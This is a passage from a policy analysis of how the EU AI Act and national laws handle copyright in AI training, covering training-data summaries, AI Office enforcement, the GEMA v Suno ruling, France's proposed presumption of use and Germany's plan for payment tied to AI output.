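xAI is making this argument in the United States against a Californian law that requires a high-level summary similar to the EU's. The company says the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The case concerns the US Constitution, so it will not decide what the EU may require. But it shows that a company may fight even a general summary, which would reveal far less than a list of works.

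The practical objection is at least as strong. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that developers would find it practically impossible to comply with another Californian bill, which would make them identify the registered works they used. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to compare the data with, and ownership information on the open web is often missing or impossible to verify. Mullin also expects such a law to entrench the largest companies, presumably because they can best afford the work.

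Identifying owners would be even harder in the EU, where copyright needs no registration. Holiday photographs and long forum posts can also be protected, and no register covers them. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than a billion images. At one second per image, identifying the owners of a billion images would take almost 32 years without a break. Software could speed this up, but it could not identify owners who aren't recorded anywhere.

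Orr, a critic of the companies, argues that even detailed lists would not create accountability, because they show what went into a dataset but not why. This is a good point about bias, where the reasons for a choice matter. It is less convincing for copyright, because an illustrator who wants to object or ask for a licence fee mainly needs to know whether the company used her drawings.

### Letting authors search instead

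The trade-secret argument is strongest for the proportions in which data sources are mixed and for filtering methods, both of which the template already leaves out. It is weaker for the names of websites, since site owners who check their visitor logs can see the crawlers anyway. Orr observes that copyright lawsuits have also given developers a reason to stay vague, because a list of works would be evidence against them. That incentive is a reason to ask for proof that a given detail is a trade secret, though not a reason to doubt that trade secrets exist.

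The practical objection applies to a catalogue in which the company has to list every work with its owner's name. It is much weaker against a search service, where the author supplies the picture, text or web address and the company checks whether its training data contains a match. The company doesn't have to work out who owns a billion images, and competitors never see the whole list. To stop competitors from reconstructing the list through millions of queries, the company could ask users to show a connection to the work and limit how often they search.

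The Commission has recommended a modest version of this. Under the explanatory notice, providers should tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain that isn't in the summary. But this is voluntary, and it covers websites, not individual works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention such a service in the three summaries compared above.

Lawmakers could make the service compulsory and extend it to works. Like content codes, it would miss some extracts and altered copies. Authors would have to trust a "no" unless a court or the AI Office could check it against the data. A presumption of use would instead address the lack of information by making the provider show that it had not used the work. Either approach depends on companies keeping good records of what they trained on, and the Commission's allowance for gaps in the summaries of older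 models suggests that some have not kept them.

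## Who enforces the duties, and what can an author do with them?

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's copyright duties, while courts enforce copyright itself. The Office can order a company to publish a proper summary and fine it for refusing, but it can't award an author anything. To get damages, she has to prove in court that the company copied her work, and the copying must have been illegal under the law the court applies.

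### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can now request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

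The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of turnover once turnover exceeds €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, most of a year's revenue, while a group with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Authors receive no share of the fines.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as a sequence that begins with requests for information. A provider that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. A refusal alone can lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Requests for information may be the most useful power for copyright, because they let the Office see unpublished copyright policies.

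The Office prefers to start informally, with technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when they are not enough. But it describes them mainly as a way to reduce the risks of the most advanced models and does not mention copyright.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler infers that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code of Practice or to comply with its three chapters by other means. One of those chapters covers copyright, so the Office may well be asking about copyright policies too.

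The enforcement reported in the news concerns safety. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new powers. In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Office is reportedly looking into training-data summaries as well. By early December there was no public sign of a fine over the copyright duties, though four months is a short time for such a case. Still, the Office evidently has to divide its attention between copyright and safety.

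The Office can't yet fine a company for a missing summary if the model was released in 2024, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. The grace period depends on when the model reached the market, so a model released in 2026 gets none, even if its developer trained it on web pages collected in 2019.

### The limit in recital 108

Under recital 108, the AI Office should check whether a provider has fulfilled its two copyright duties, but it should not check the training data work by work for infringement. It can find that a company has no copyright policy, that its crawlers ignore robots.txt, or that its summary lacks the required list of domains. The courts decide whether the company unlawfully copied a particular novel.

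This division makes sense. To decide whether copying one novel was lawful, the Office would have to establish who owns the rights, whether a valid opt-out existed on the day of the download, whether the copy was lawfully accessible and whether an exception applied. No regulator could do that for billions of files. The Office would also have to rule on questions that the Court of Justice has not yet answered.

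But the recital shouldn't stop the Office from looking at individual works at all. Suppose it picks five hundred websites with clear opt-outs and asks a provider whether their content is in the training data. If the answer is yes for three hundred of them, the policy doesn't work. The Office would have tested the policy on a sample of works without deciding whether anyone's copyright was infringed. A duty to identify and respect opt-outs would mean little if the Office could only read the policy and never test it, so if a provider objected that the recital rules out this kind of assessment, the objection would seem weak.

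### One author's attempt

Suppose an author in Cologne publishes some of her children's stories on her own website. In January 2025 she blocks an American company's crawler in robots.txt. In 2026 the company releases a new model in the EU, and the model writes stories about a hero who closely resembles hers.

If the text and data mining exception covers AI training, the author's opt-out means that the company needs her permission under EU law to mine her stories. But the opt-out keeps the crawler out only if the crawler is programmed to follow it.

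Her site is too small to appear in the summary's list of domains, but the summary lists the crawler, and her server logs show forty visits from it after January 2025. The visits are good evidence that the crawler ignored her opt-out, but not that the company trained on the stories.

**The complaint to the company.** She sends the company the logs and asks whether her stories were in the training data. If it has signed the Code, it has to deal with her complaint. It apologises, blames an outdated copy of her robots.txt and promises to follow the current file from now on. The complaint ends there because the Code gives her no further remedy. If the company hasn't signed, she can still write to it, but it hasn't committed to dealing with her complaint.

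**The report to the AI Office.** Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, so the author sends it the same logs. They are most useful if many other website owners report the same crawler, because a pattern suggests that the company's policy has failed. The Office could then ask for the company's crawling instructions, require changes and impose a fine. The author would still not learn whether the company infringed her copyright. The AI Act expressly gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. It gives authors no such right, so she probably can't insist on a decision.

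If the author sues the company, she can ask the court to order it to stop, to make it disclose how it used her stories, and to award damages. She has to show that she holds the rights and that the company copied the stories. If the company relies on the text and data mining exception, she can respond that she had opted out. But her logs prove only that a crawler downloaded the pages. She still has to show that the downloaded copies were used to train the model. If the pages were downloaded to a server abroad, perhaps in Virginia, the court also has to decide which country's law applies there.

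### Suing over the AI Act itself

The AI Act does not expressly allow authors to sue a company for breaching it, so she may not be able to avoid these difficulties that way. The duty to have a copyright policy is probably not directly enforceable under private law, according to Corint Media's *Beteiligung zum Fragebogen der EU-Kommission* (2026). Corint Media is a German collecting society for broadcasters and publishers and would benefit if the duty were enforceable, so its doubts carry some weight.

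Corint Media sees at best one route for an author, Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which requires anyone who culpably breaches a law meant to protect another person to pay for the resulting damage. The author would therefore have to show that the AI Act's duties are meant to protect people like her, and not only the general public.

An author has a reasonable argument that she can bring a private claim over the training-data summary, since its stated purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The duty to have a copyright policy also refers specifically to copyright holders' opt-outs. But the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce these duties, and recital 108 leaves the enforcement of copyright to copyright law. A court could conclude that lawmakers deliberately excluded private claims.

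Even if she won on this point, she would have to prove what loss the breach caused her. If the company's summary lacks a list of domains, she would have to prove that a complete list would have led to a licence fee or a successful lawsuit, and her site was too small to be listed anyway. If the company ignored her opt-out, her loss is much the same as in a copyright claim. A private claim would be more valuable if a court could order the company to complete its summary, but the AI Office can already do that.

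Complying with the AI Act doesn't protect a company from copyright claims either, as Reed Smith (2026) observes in a note on the music case *GEMA v Suno*.

### Proving that a company used a work

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, claimants have to show that their work was in the training data, and they usually succeed only if it is recognisable in the output. *GEMA v Suno* shows how much effort proving this can take, even though Suno, an American music generator company, did not dispute that it had trained on the songs.

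The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA prompted Suno's service with each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, then compared the resulting melodies with the originals. GEMA needed four attempts for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", all with identical prompts. The court treated the prompts as simple and held Suno responsible for the output. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026) doubts this, arguing that so many attempts look more like a user steering the service towards infringement.

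The criticism is partly convincing on who is responsible, but less so on whether the model had stored the songs. GEMA had typed in only words, so a recognisable melody couldn't have come from the prompt. The author in Cologne couldn't use the same method, because if she pasted in a whole story, the model could repeat it without having trained on it. She would have to enter only the first few lines and see whether the model continued with her own sentences. A similar hero would prove much less, since the model could have learned about the character from reviews.

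The Munich judgment is 137 pages long and covers only six songs. Freshfields concludes that this kind of proof will be difficult for large collections, and that better output filters could make it even harder. A filter stops the model from showing a memorised text but leaves the text in the model, so a company could reduce infringing output and hide the evidence at the same time. Two further cases, about the German children's book series *Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss* and *Das NEINhorn*, are pending before the same court.

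### Which law applies to training abroad?

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims. Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by circumventing the platform's copy protection and had trained its models in the United States, as SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains. The court applied two countries' laws to the same songs:

| What Suno did | Where | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
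| Copied the songs for training | United States | US | Infringement, no fair use |
| Kept the songs in its models | Germany, where servers hosted the models | German | Infringement, no mining exception |
| Generated similar songs | Germany | German | Infringement, and Suno is responsible |

Copyright is territorial, so a German copyright doesn't cover copying in America. The EU's Rome II regulation requires courts to apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. The Munich judges therefore had to decide whether American law allowed the training.

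American law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The Munich court found that all four factors counted against Suno, mainly because its output was so close to the originals. American judges had accepted AI training as fair use in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, but Freshfields notes that both decisions depended on the models not producing substantially similar output.

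The author in Cologne could then lose an American-law claim over the training if the model has learned from her stories but doesn't reproduce them. Her opt-out would help little, because it limits an exception in EU law and fair use is a separate rule.

The author might not get the American claim before a German court. The Munich judges accepted such a claim under a provision that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against the same infringer in one court. According to Freshfields, German lawmakers wrote the provision for infringers who move around Germany, such as concert organisers, and other rights holders can't rely on it. A collecting society that holds the necessary rights would have to sue for her, or she would need another basis for jurisdiction.

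The Munich judgment is from a court of first instance and was not final when the two law firms wrote about it in August and September. The judges appointed no independent experts on the technology, the music or American law. In a case brought by Getty Images, the UK High Court had heard extensive technical evidence and found no copies inside the model. The Munich ruling, which GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls a landmark victory, may not survive the higher courts in its present form.

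Authors sometimes fare at least as well under American law. SKW Schwarz reports that on 20 July 2026 a US court approved a settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic* of roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, more than $1.4 billion in total. The case involved pirated copies, so authors can't expect similar sums for books that a company obtained lawfully.

If the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy extends to training abroad, as recital 106 suggests, the AI Office could fine the company for ignoring an opt-out in Virginia, even if a court hearing the author's claim found the same downloads lawful under American law. The author would get no compensation under that duty.

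In the speech that Cornelißen describes, Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, concludes from the case that a rule addressing only training is not enough if foreign law governs the training. Germany therefore also wants providers to prove that they complied with EU copyright law, wherever they trained their models.

### The French presumption of use

France has been working on a remedy for the problem of proof. In December 2025 Senator Laure Darcos and several colleagues introduced a bill to create a presumption of use, a rule by which a court assumes that a company used a work unless the company shows otherwise. The text appears in Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). It would work as follows in a civil case:

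1. The author presents an indication that makes it plausible that the provider used her work. It can relate to the development or deployment of the AI system, or to its output.
2. The court presumes that the provider used the work.
3. The provider can rebut the presumption by proving that it did not.

If German law had such a rule, the author in Cologne could present her server logs. The company would then have to search its records or lose on the question of use. The rule would presume only use, not infringement, so the company could still defend itself by showing that it had a licence or that an exception covered the use.

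The rule would also apply to cases already before the courts when it enters into force. That would help authors whose works companies used years ago, but it would also subject companies to the rule for data they collected when they had no reason to keep records of it.

The bill's supporters want to change how AI companies and rights holders negotiate, as well as how courts decide cases. The French Sénat says the bill is meant to correct an imbalance of information and encourage companies to make agreements, after talks between them and rights holders failed to produce a common solution. The deputy Emmanuel Maurel told the National Assembly that the bill would make up for insufficient transparency about training data (Maurel, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*). *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the law journal *La Semaine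 Juridique*, argues on fundamental rights grounds that secrecy about training data deprives authors of an effective remedy and empties their intellectual property of substance.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and a committee of the National Assembly approved it unchanged around the beginning of June. The bill then ran out of time that month (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). On 18 November the committee approved a compromise amendment, so a future law may differ from the June text (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The bill was on the agenda again on 19 November, but deputies from President Macron's party and then from the far-right National Rally tried to slow it down (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*), and deputies again didn't reach it in time (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). One day later, France's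 government joined the November call for an EU law.

### Objections to reversing the burden of proof

Normally, an accuser has to prove the facts. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the bill breaks with this principle because almost anything could count as an indication that a work was used. Works of the same genre or period often resemble each other, so a claimant could point to a vague similarity and leave the company to prove it didn't use the work. Rudoni quotes wording about similarities between the work and the output that isn't in the June text of the bill's article, but that text does allow indications from the output and sets no minimum.

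The deputy Prisca Thevenot's *Amendement N°AC15* would have required a set of "concordant and serious" indications instead of a single one (Thevenot, 2026), but the committee left the article unchanged in June. Thevenot's version seems better, provided that courts don't in effect require proof of training. A character who resembles the author's would not be enough to meet it, but server logs together with an output that continues the author's own sentences would.

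Rudoni also argues that a company can't prove it did *not* use a work, since nobody can find a single work among a model's billions of parameters. This is true of the parameters, but a company can search its training data. If it has kept the data and finds no trace of the work, a court could accept that as sufficient. The objection is much stronger when a company has deleted old datasets, or when the work may appear in translation or in extracts. A small developer that trained on someone else's collection may also struggle to afford the search.

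The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also advises parliament on bills. It examined the proposal at the request of the Senate's president in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026). Rudoni reports that it suggested a court could appoint an expert, and asks why a presumption would then be needed, since claimants can already request an expert. One answer is that an expert can only examine records that exist. If a company has kept none, the claimant may lose for lack of evidence unless a presumption shifts that risk to the company.

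Opponents doubt that the presumption is constitutional, since it could amount in practice to a presumption of liability. According to the Sénat, the Conseil d'État found no conflict with the constitution or EU law, though it recommended some adjustments. Rudoni replies that this opinion concerned the principle and that problems could arise in practice, and also expects many opportunistic lawsuits. The digital industry warns that some models could be withdrawn from France, but it gives no examples (Boero, 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*).

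The deputy Éric Bothorel proposed lifting the presumption for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but the committee rejected his *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026). The amendment would have rewarded companies for complying and kept French law closer to the EU's. But a compliant summary need not name individual works, so the author would lose the presumption and still have no way to find out whether the company had used her stories.

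Mogens Jensen, a Danish member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, proposes a similar presumption for commercial AI systems that don't meet transparency requirements (Jensen, 2026, *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*). Jensen's draft also asks states to make providers disclose training data in a form that rights holders can use in court. The presumption makes more sense with this stricter disclosure, because a company that complied would have given authors the information that the presumption is meant to replace. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and its assembly can't make binding law.

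A presumption doesn't solve the problem of training done abroad. Under Rome II, legal presumptions generally come from the law that governs the claim. If American law governs copying in Virginia, a French or German presumption probably wouldn't apply to it. The presumption could still help with copies and outputs in Europe.

### How much better enforcement the AI Act can provide

Weimer asked for better means of enforcing existing copyright. The AI Office could provide some of these under its present powers by insisting on complete lists of domains, testing opt-outs with samples and investigating crawlers that many website owners complain about. These steps would matter most where the problem is a company's general practice.

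They would not show the author in Cologne whether the company trained on her stories, or bring her any money. To get either, she needs rules on evidence and remedies, which belong to copyright law and civil procedure. Most of what Weimer asked for therefore falls outside the AI Act, whose Recital 108 confirms that lawmakers chose to leave individual infringements to the courts.

Court cases would still be slow even with better evidence rules. Jensen warns that platforms can keep earning money from content during long proceedings, while publishers lose revenue they can't recover. Robert Kneschke's case over a 2021 download was still undecided in the autumn of 2026. A presumption could shorten the argument over whether a company used a work, but the parties would still have to argue about opt-outs, exceptions and foreign law.

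If several states adopted their own presumptions, the same company might have to prove its innocence in France but not in Belgium, which is a reason to settle the rule at EU level. The November call apparently did not mention a presumption, but the Commission could start from the French text if it wanted to include one.

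## Why do the duties not lead to payment, and what would?

Better enforcement would make companies respect more opt-outs but would not make them pay authors. A company that finds an opt-out can offer the author a fee or leave her work out of its training data. Either choice complies with the AI Act, and leaving the work out costs almost nothing. If the author has not opted out and the text and data mining exception covers AI training, the company may use the work for free.

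The duties therefore bring an author money only if a company wants her particular work enough to negotiate for it. Removing one novel from a training set of a million makes practically no difference to a language model, but a music generator trained without a major record company's catalogue is probably worse, so the record company can negotiate payment.

### Who gets a licence

Recent music deals fit this explanation. Warner Music has an agreement with Suno, and Universal Music has one with Udio, a competing music generator (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). Both agreements ended lawsuits. The record companies had large catalogues and could afford to sue, which few songwriters can do on their own.

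The best evidence for the EU as a whole comes from Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025 and sent the member states a questionnaire on licensing. A draft summary of the replies, the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), covers twenty states' answers on AI:

- Half of the states knew of no licences for generative AI in their country. The rest reported early negotiations or signed agreements, mostly in music and the press.
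- Four said that rights holders had negotiated individually with AI companies, and one reported a collective licence. Fourteen had no agreements to report or did not know how the parties had reached them.
- Sixteen could not say whether the licences covered only training or also the generation of output.

These answers, now a year old, record what governments had heard. Many contracts are confidential, so the true number of deals is probably higher. According to the summary, collecting societies for music, sound design, visual art and architecture in one country had opted out on behalf of the works they represent and received no response. Their opt-outs may have kept some works out of training, but they did not lead to negotiations.

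The Council of the European Union published the final paper under the same title on 8 December 2025. The paper describes contracts in this area as "limited and fragmented". It lists seven possible changes to EU rules, none of which is a statutory right to payment. Several would make licences easier to conclude, for example through licensing terms recognised across the EU or a shared infrastructure for collective licensing.

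The Danish questionnaire also asked about the press publishers' right to forbid certain online uses. Eight of the nineteen states that answered knew of no licence under that right. One online company had agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 countries, but one state reported that other companies had not seriously negotiated. In another state, a collecting society gave up its authorisation after the culture ministry had rejected its proposed prices and several publishers had left.

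A right to refuse does not secure payment if the other side can do without the content or wait longer. Some governments were open to arbitration, including final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. This discourages extreme demands, but the procedure can be slow, and it requires that somebody has already asked for a licence.

### Four ways to pay

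| Design | Who pays | For what | Through whom | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The AI company | Permission to use certain works | Directly, or through a publisher or record company | Both sides |
| Collective licence | The AI company | Permission to use all the works a society represents | A collecting society | The company, and authors who keep these rights out of the society |
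| Remuneration right for training | The company that trains the model | Training that the law permits | A collecting society | Authors, only if the law keeps the opt-out |
| Payment tied to output | The provider of the AI service or, in some versions, its business users | Generating content in the EU | A collecting society | Authors can refuse training only if the law keeps the opt-out |

**Individual licences** leave the price to the parties. A publisher can demand more for a valuable archive, refuse a company it distrusts, and limit what the company does with the texts. The cost of negotiating can easily exceed the fee for a single poem.

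**Collective licences** reduce this cost. Authors transfer their AI rights to a collecting society, which offers companies the whole collection on standard terms and divides the income among them. GEMA has designed such a licence for music. According to GEMA's *Two components*, it covers every provider of generative AI services on the German market, wherever the training takes place, and a second component covers later uses of the generated music. A company can still decline the licence and argue that it doesn't need one.

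The society also needs authority from each author. In the Suno case, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026) quotes supplementary agreements that give GEMA the exclusive right to license works for AI training and output. The case concerned only six songs, yet GEMA still had no such agreement with one of the composers.

Extended collective licensing would fill these gaps by letting a society represent authors who have never joined, unless they object. Corint Media says its members, who are publishers and broadcasters, are wary of having to object and prefer to decide for themselves how to sell their content. The society sees more use for the idea where there are many individual authors, such as writers and composers.

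**A remuneration right for training** removes the negotiation. The law allows the training, the company owes a payment for it, and a collecting society collects and distributes the money. Lawmakers could keep or abolish the opt-out. VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers and their publishers, cites one scholar who would abolish it for AI training and introduce a statutory payment in return, and another who would abolish it without any payment.

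Germany's sixteen federal states also favour a statutory claim. Their joint broadcasting commission wants payment for both the training and the use of generative AI, according to heise online's *Countries Want Royalties for AI*. ("Countries" is a mistranslation of *Länder*, the German states.) Charging for training alone is weaker because a company can train outside the EU, where a European right to payment may not apply.

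**A payment tied to output** avoids that problem by charging for what the system generates in Europe. It resembles the levy that many EU countries charge on devices and storage media because people use them to make private copies of music and films. The manufacturer or importer pays a flat amount, and collecting societies distribute it without a record of what each owner copied.

Scholars and collecting societies have proposed several versions of a levy. Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, would charge commercial providers and operators of AI systems (Drexl 2025). They would pay even if the output did not copy a work and even if they had not used a particular author's works. Only authors, not publishers, could claim the money. Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, also proposes a levy to return part of the profits from generative AI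 to artists.

Robert Staats, an executive board member of VG Wort, outlined another version in a talk published as Initiative Urheberrecht's *KI* (2025). The payment would cover kinds of work that companies can be expected to use for training. Businesses and professionals who use an AI system would owe it, so an advertising agency might have to pay for the pictures it generates. Lawmakers would set the criteria for the rates, and collecting societies would use those criteria to calculate flat fees.

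The designs can also be combined. In *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, the copyright scholar Senftleben (2026) contrasts the trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payment and discusses how they could work together. Germany's model is one attempt to combine the two.

### What Germany told the Commission

On 27 November 2026, a week after the November call, the news agency dpa reported on Germany's reply to the Commission's copyright consultation. The government had not published the reply itself by the next day, so the details come from press reports. Cornelißen gives the fullest account:

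1. Providers of generative AI services pay when their systems generate content, such as texts, music or videos, that competes with human works.
2. They pay collecting societies, which distribute the money to rights holders.
3. Only rights holders who make their works available for training free of charge get a share.
4. Rights holders who opt out get no share but can negotiate their own licences.
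5. Anyone who offers models in the EU has to prove compliance with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.
6. Opting out becomes easier, and rights holders can check whether companies have respected their opt-outs.

Schwarzkopp reports that the aim is to give rights holders a fair share of the value AI creates in the EU. The government also wants the Commission to examine whether copyright law has gaps where AI services summarise news articles, and whether publishers can enforce their existing right. Publishers lose advertising and subscription income when readers no longer visit their sites.

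This is Germany's model, not the joint position of the fifteen states. Hesse reports that the states together asked for appropriate payment, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they agreed on a charge for output or on excluding authors who opt out.

Hubig, the justice minister, had explained the main idea at a copyright conference on 9 November. Cornelißen quotes her as saying that payment should depend on where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". Authors would not have to find traces of their work in a chatbot's answers to be paid. EU law would also apply to content generated in the EU even if the model was trained in the United States. The Suno ruling had just made the problem of training there obvious.

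Hubig had been more cautious a year earlier. In November 2025, she hoped for clear court rulings and said lawmakers would have to discuss changes if the licensing market did not noticeably recover, according to Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), an alliance of German authors' organisations. Germany's coalition agreement promises authors fair payment for works used to develop generative AI. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) argued in July that this promise did not call for new payment obligations or levies. The government evidently now reads it differently or has decided to go further.

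Point 5 is closest to the AI Act, but it goes beyond the Act's duty to have a copyright policy. Under the German proposal, a provider would have to show that it had actually complied with copyright law. It would presumably need records of what it downloaded, which opt-outs it found and which licences it held. The reports don't explain who would examine this evidence or what would happen if a provider had lost it. Schwarzkopp doubts that this duty can do much about tools like Suno that are already widely used.

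It is also unclear how a rights holder joins the payment scheme. If authors join simply by not opting out, nearly every author in Europe would qualify. If they have to release their works expressly, companies could still use the work of an author who never hears about the scheme under the exception, and she would receive nothing. Including everyone who hasn't opted out is simpler and fairer to authors, but the society would still have to find them.

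### Two novelists

Suppose the German model becomes law and two novelists, Anna and Clara, each publish a book. Anna allows AI companies to train on hers and registers with a collecting society, while Clara opts out. The amounts below are invented because the reports give no rates.

Providers earn €5 billion a year in the EU from generating text that competes with human writing, and the law sets the payment at 2% of this, or €100 million. The collecting societies keep 10% for their costs and divide the remaining €90 million among 300,000 writers. If Anna gets an average share, she receives €300 a year without having to show that anyone trained on her novel.

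Clara receives nothing from this fund, but an AI company might pay her €3,000 for a three-year licence. Anna collects €900 over the same period, so Clara does better on average only if her chance of getting the deal is above 30%. A bestselling author with a good agent may have a chance that high, but most novelists probably don't, given how few licences the member states could report.

Clara may also not want machines to learn from her writing, and the German model allows for that. But AI-generated novels compete with her book as much as with Anna's. Excluding her from payment makes sense if authors are paid for contributing to training, but it is hard to justify if they are paid for lost sales. The German model uses competition to decide when companies pay, and contribution to training to decide who receives the money.

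Drexl's version would probably include Clara, because it doesn't require that a company used her work. It would compensate her for the competition, but it would also give all authors a reason to opt out, since they could keep their share of the fund and still try to sell a licence. Germany's rule avoids this by making authors choose between the two.

If half of the 300,000 writers opted out and the providers' revenue stayed the same, the others would get €600 each. This would make staying in more attractive and might limit opt-outs. Clara would be worst off if her opt-out failed. A company could train on a copy a fan had uploaded, and she would have neither a licence nor a share of the fund. She would have to sue and face all the problems of proof that Anna avoids. For authors like her, the sixth point of Germany's reply matters more than the payment.

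### Higher prices and fewer models

The German government itself warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or limit their availability. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the payment on to customers. At the invented rate of 2%, a €20 subscription would cost at most 40 cents more, and less if only part of its use counted as competing content. At 30%, the increase could reach €6. The strength of the objection therefore depends mainly on the rate, which nobody has proposed yet.

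Free services are harder to deal with because a free chatbot that writes a million stories may earn almost nothing from them, so a percentage of its revenue would bring authors very little. GEMA's licence includes a minimum payment that depends on how much output a service generates. This ensures payment even when revenue is low, but the provider would then have to pay for every free story and might restrict the free version.

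A company can avoid a payment for output only by not offering its service in the EU. A large company is very unlikely to give up all its European revenue to save 2% of it. A small developer might leave because of the paperwork, especially if it had to report to separate societies in twenty-seven countries. An exemption below a certain revenue and a single place to pay would make this less likely.

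Companies that already license their training data object that they would pay twice. Staats replies that training and output are different uses with different payers. This answer works for his own model, in which the business user owes the output payment, but less well for Germany's, in which the company that licensed the data may also provide the service. Lawmakers could let such a company deduct its licence fees, but it might then pay authors who had opted out instead of those in the fund.

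### What competes with human work?

The reports, including tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), agree that payment depends on whether AI output competes with human works. A generated song for an advertisement clearly competes with a composer's, but a summary of a user's own meeting notes does not replace anything an author would have sold. Cornelißen adds that the rule is unclear for software code and lists of test cases. Copyright also protects computer programs, so programmers could reasonably ask for a share.

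Nobody could judge billions of outputs one at a time, so a practical law would have to use categories and estimates, as levies on private copying do. The provider of a music generator might pay on all the revenue it brings in, while the provider of a general chatbot might pay on a portion based on surveys of what people use it for. If the chatbot earned €1 billion in the EU and 15% of its use consisted of stories, articles and similar content, its provider would pay on €150 million. The result would be imprecise, and providers and rightsholders would fight over the surveys, but they could settle a percentage more easily than the status of every output.

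A more basic objection is that copyright does not forbid competition. A human crime writer may read a hundred crime novels, learn from them and write a new one without owing their authors anything. Drexl answers, as reported in heise online's *Legal scholars*, that good generative models depend on human works. This gives companies a reason to share some of their income, but it does not show that each output copies anything. The payment is easier to defend as a price for unlicensed training than as compensation for competition alone. On that view, it is measured by output because output in Europe is easier to observe.

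### Who would receive the money?

Collecting societies stand to gain from this proposal. Cornelißen points out that they would manage a potentially large new source of income and deduct their costs from it. They also argued for a payment on output before the government did, though there is no proof that the government took the idea from them. GEMA (2026) complained to the German parliament that AI companies mostly train without consent or payment while their output increasingly competes with human work. The societies' interest is a good reason to regulate their costs and publish how they divide the money, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

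How to divide the money among creators would be contentious. VUT (2026), the association of independent music companies in Germany, notes that collecting societies distribute money under very different rules from those that apply to direct licences through digital distributors. The choice between the two therefore affects what individual performers earn, even if the total stays the same.

Film directors and editors have different interests from producers, who usually hold the rights needed to license a film. In BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie* (2026), film authors' associations ask for a direct claim to payment alongside licences. Without that claim, a producer could license a film for training while its editor waited for a share. The German model raises the same difficulty, because the reports use the term "rights holders" without specifying who decides for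 a film or a book. If a publisher opted out against a novelist's wishes, she could lose the payment.

Translators are another hard case. Initiative Urheberrecht (2026) told the Commission in June that companies had trained machine translation systems on professional translations without consent or pay. A translator whose commissions disappear has suffered more from AI than a novelist whose sales are stable, but a fund that pays out according to book sales would give the novelist more. Lawmakers could set aside a fixed share for each profession, but they would then have to decide how much a translator's contribution is worth compared with a novelist's. Under individual licensing, the market decides that.

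### Would the payment comply with copyright treaties?

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors an exclusive right to authorise copying. It permits exceptions only under much the same test as EU copyright law, which limits them to special cases. A law that replaced the opt-out with a payment would take away authors' power to refuse commercial training on almost any work. Payment would reduce the harm to authors, but the exception would still be so broad that it would be difficult to call it a special case.

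Germany's model is safer because it keeps the opt-out. It adds a payment to an existing exception, so authors would be better off than they are now. But if that exception is already too broad under the treaty, adding a payment might not be enough to make it comply.

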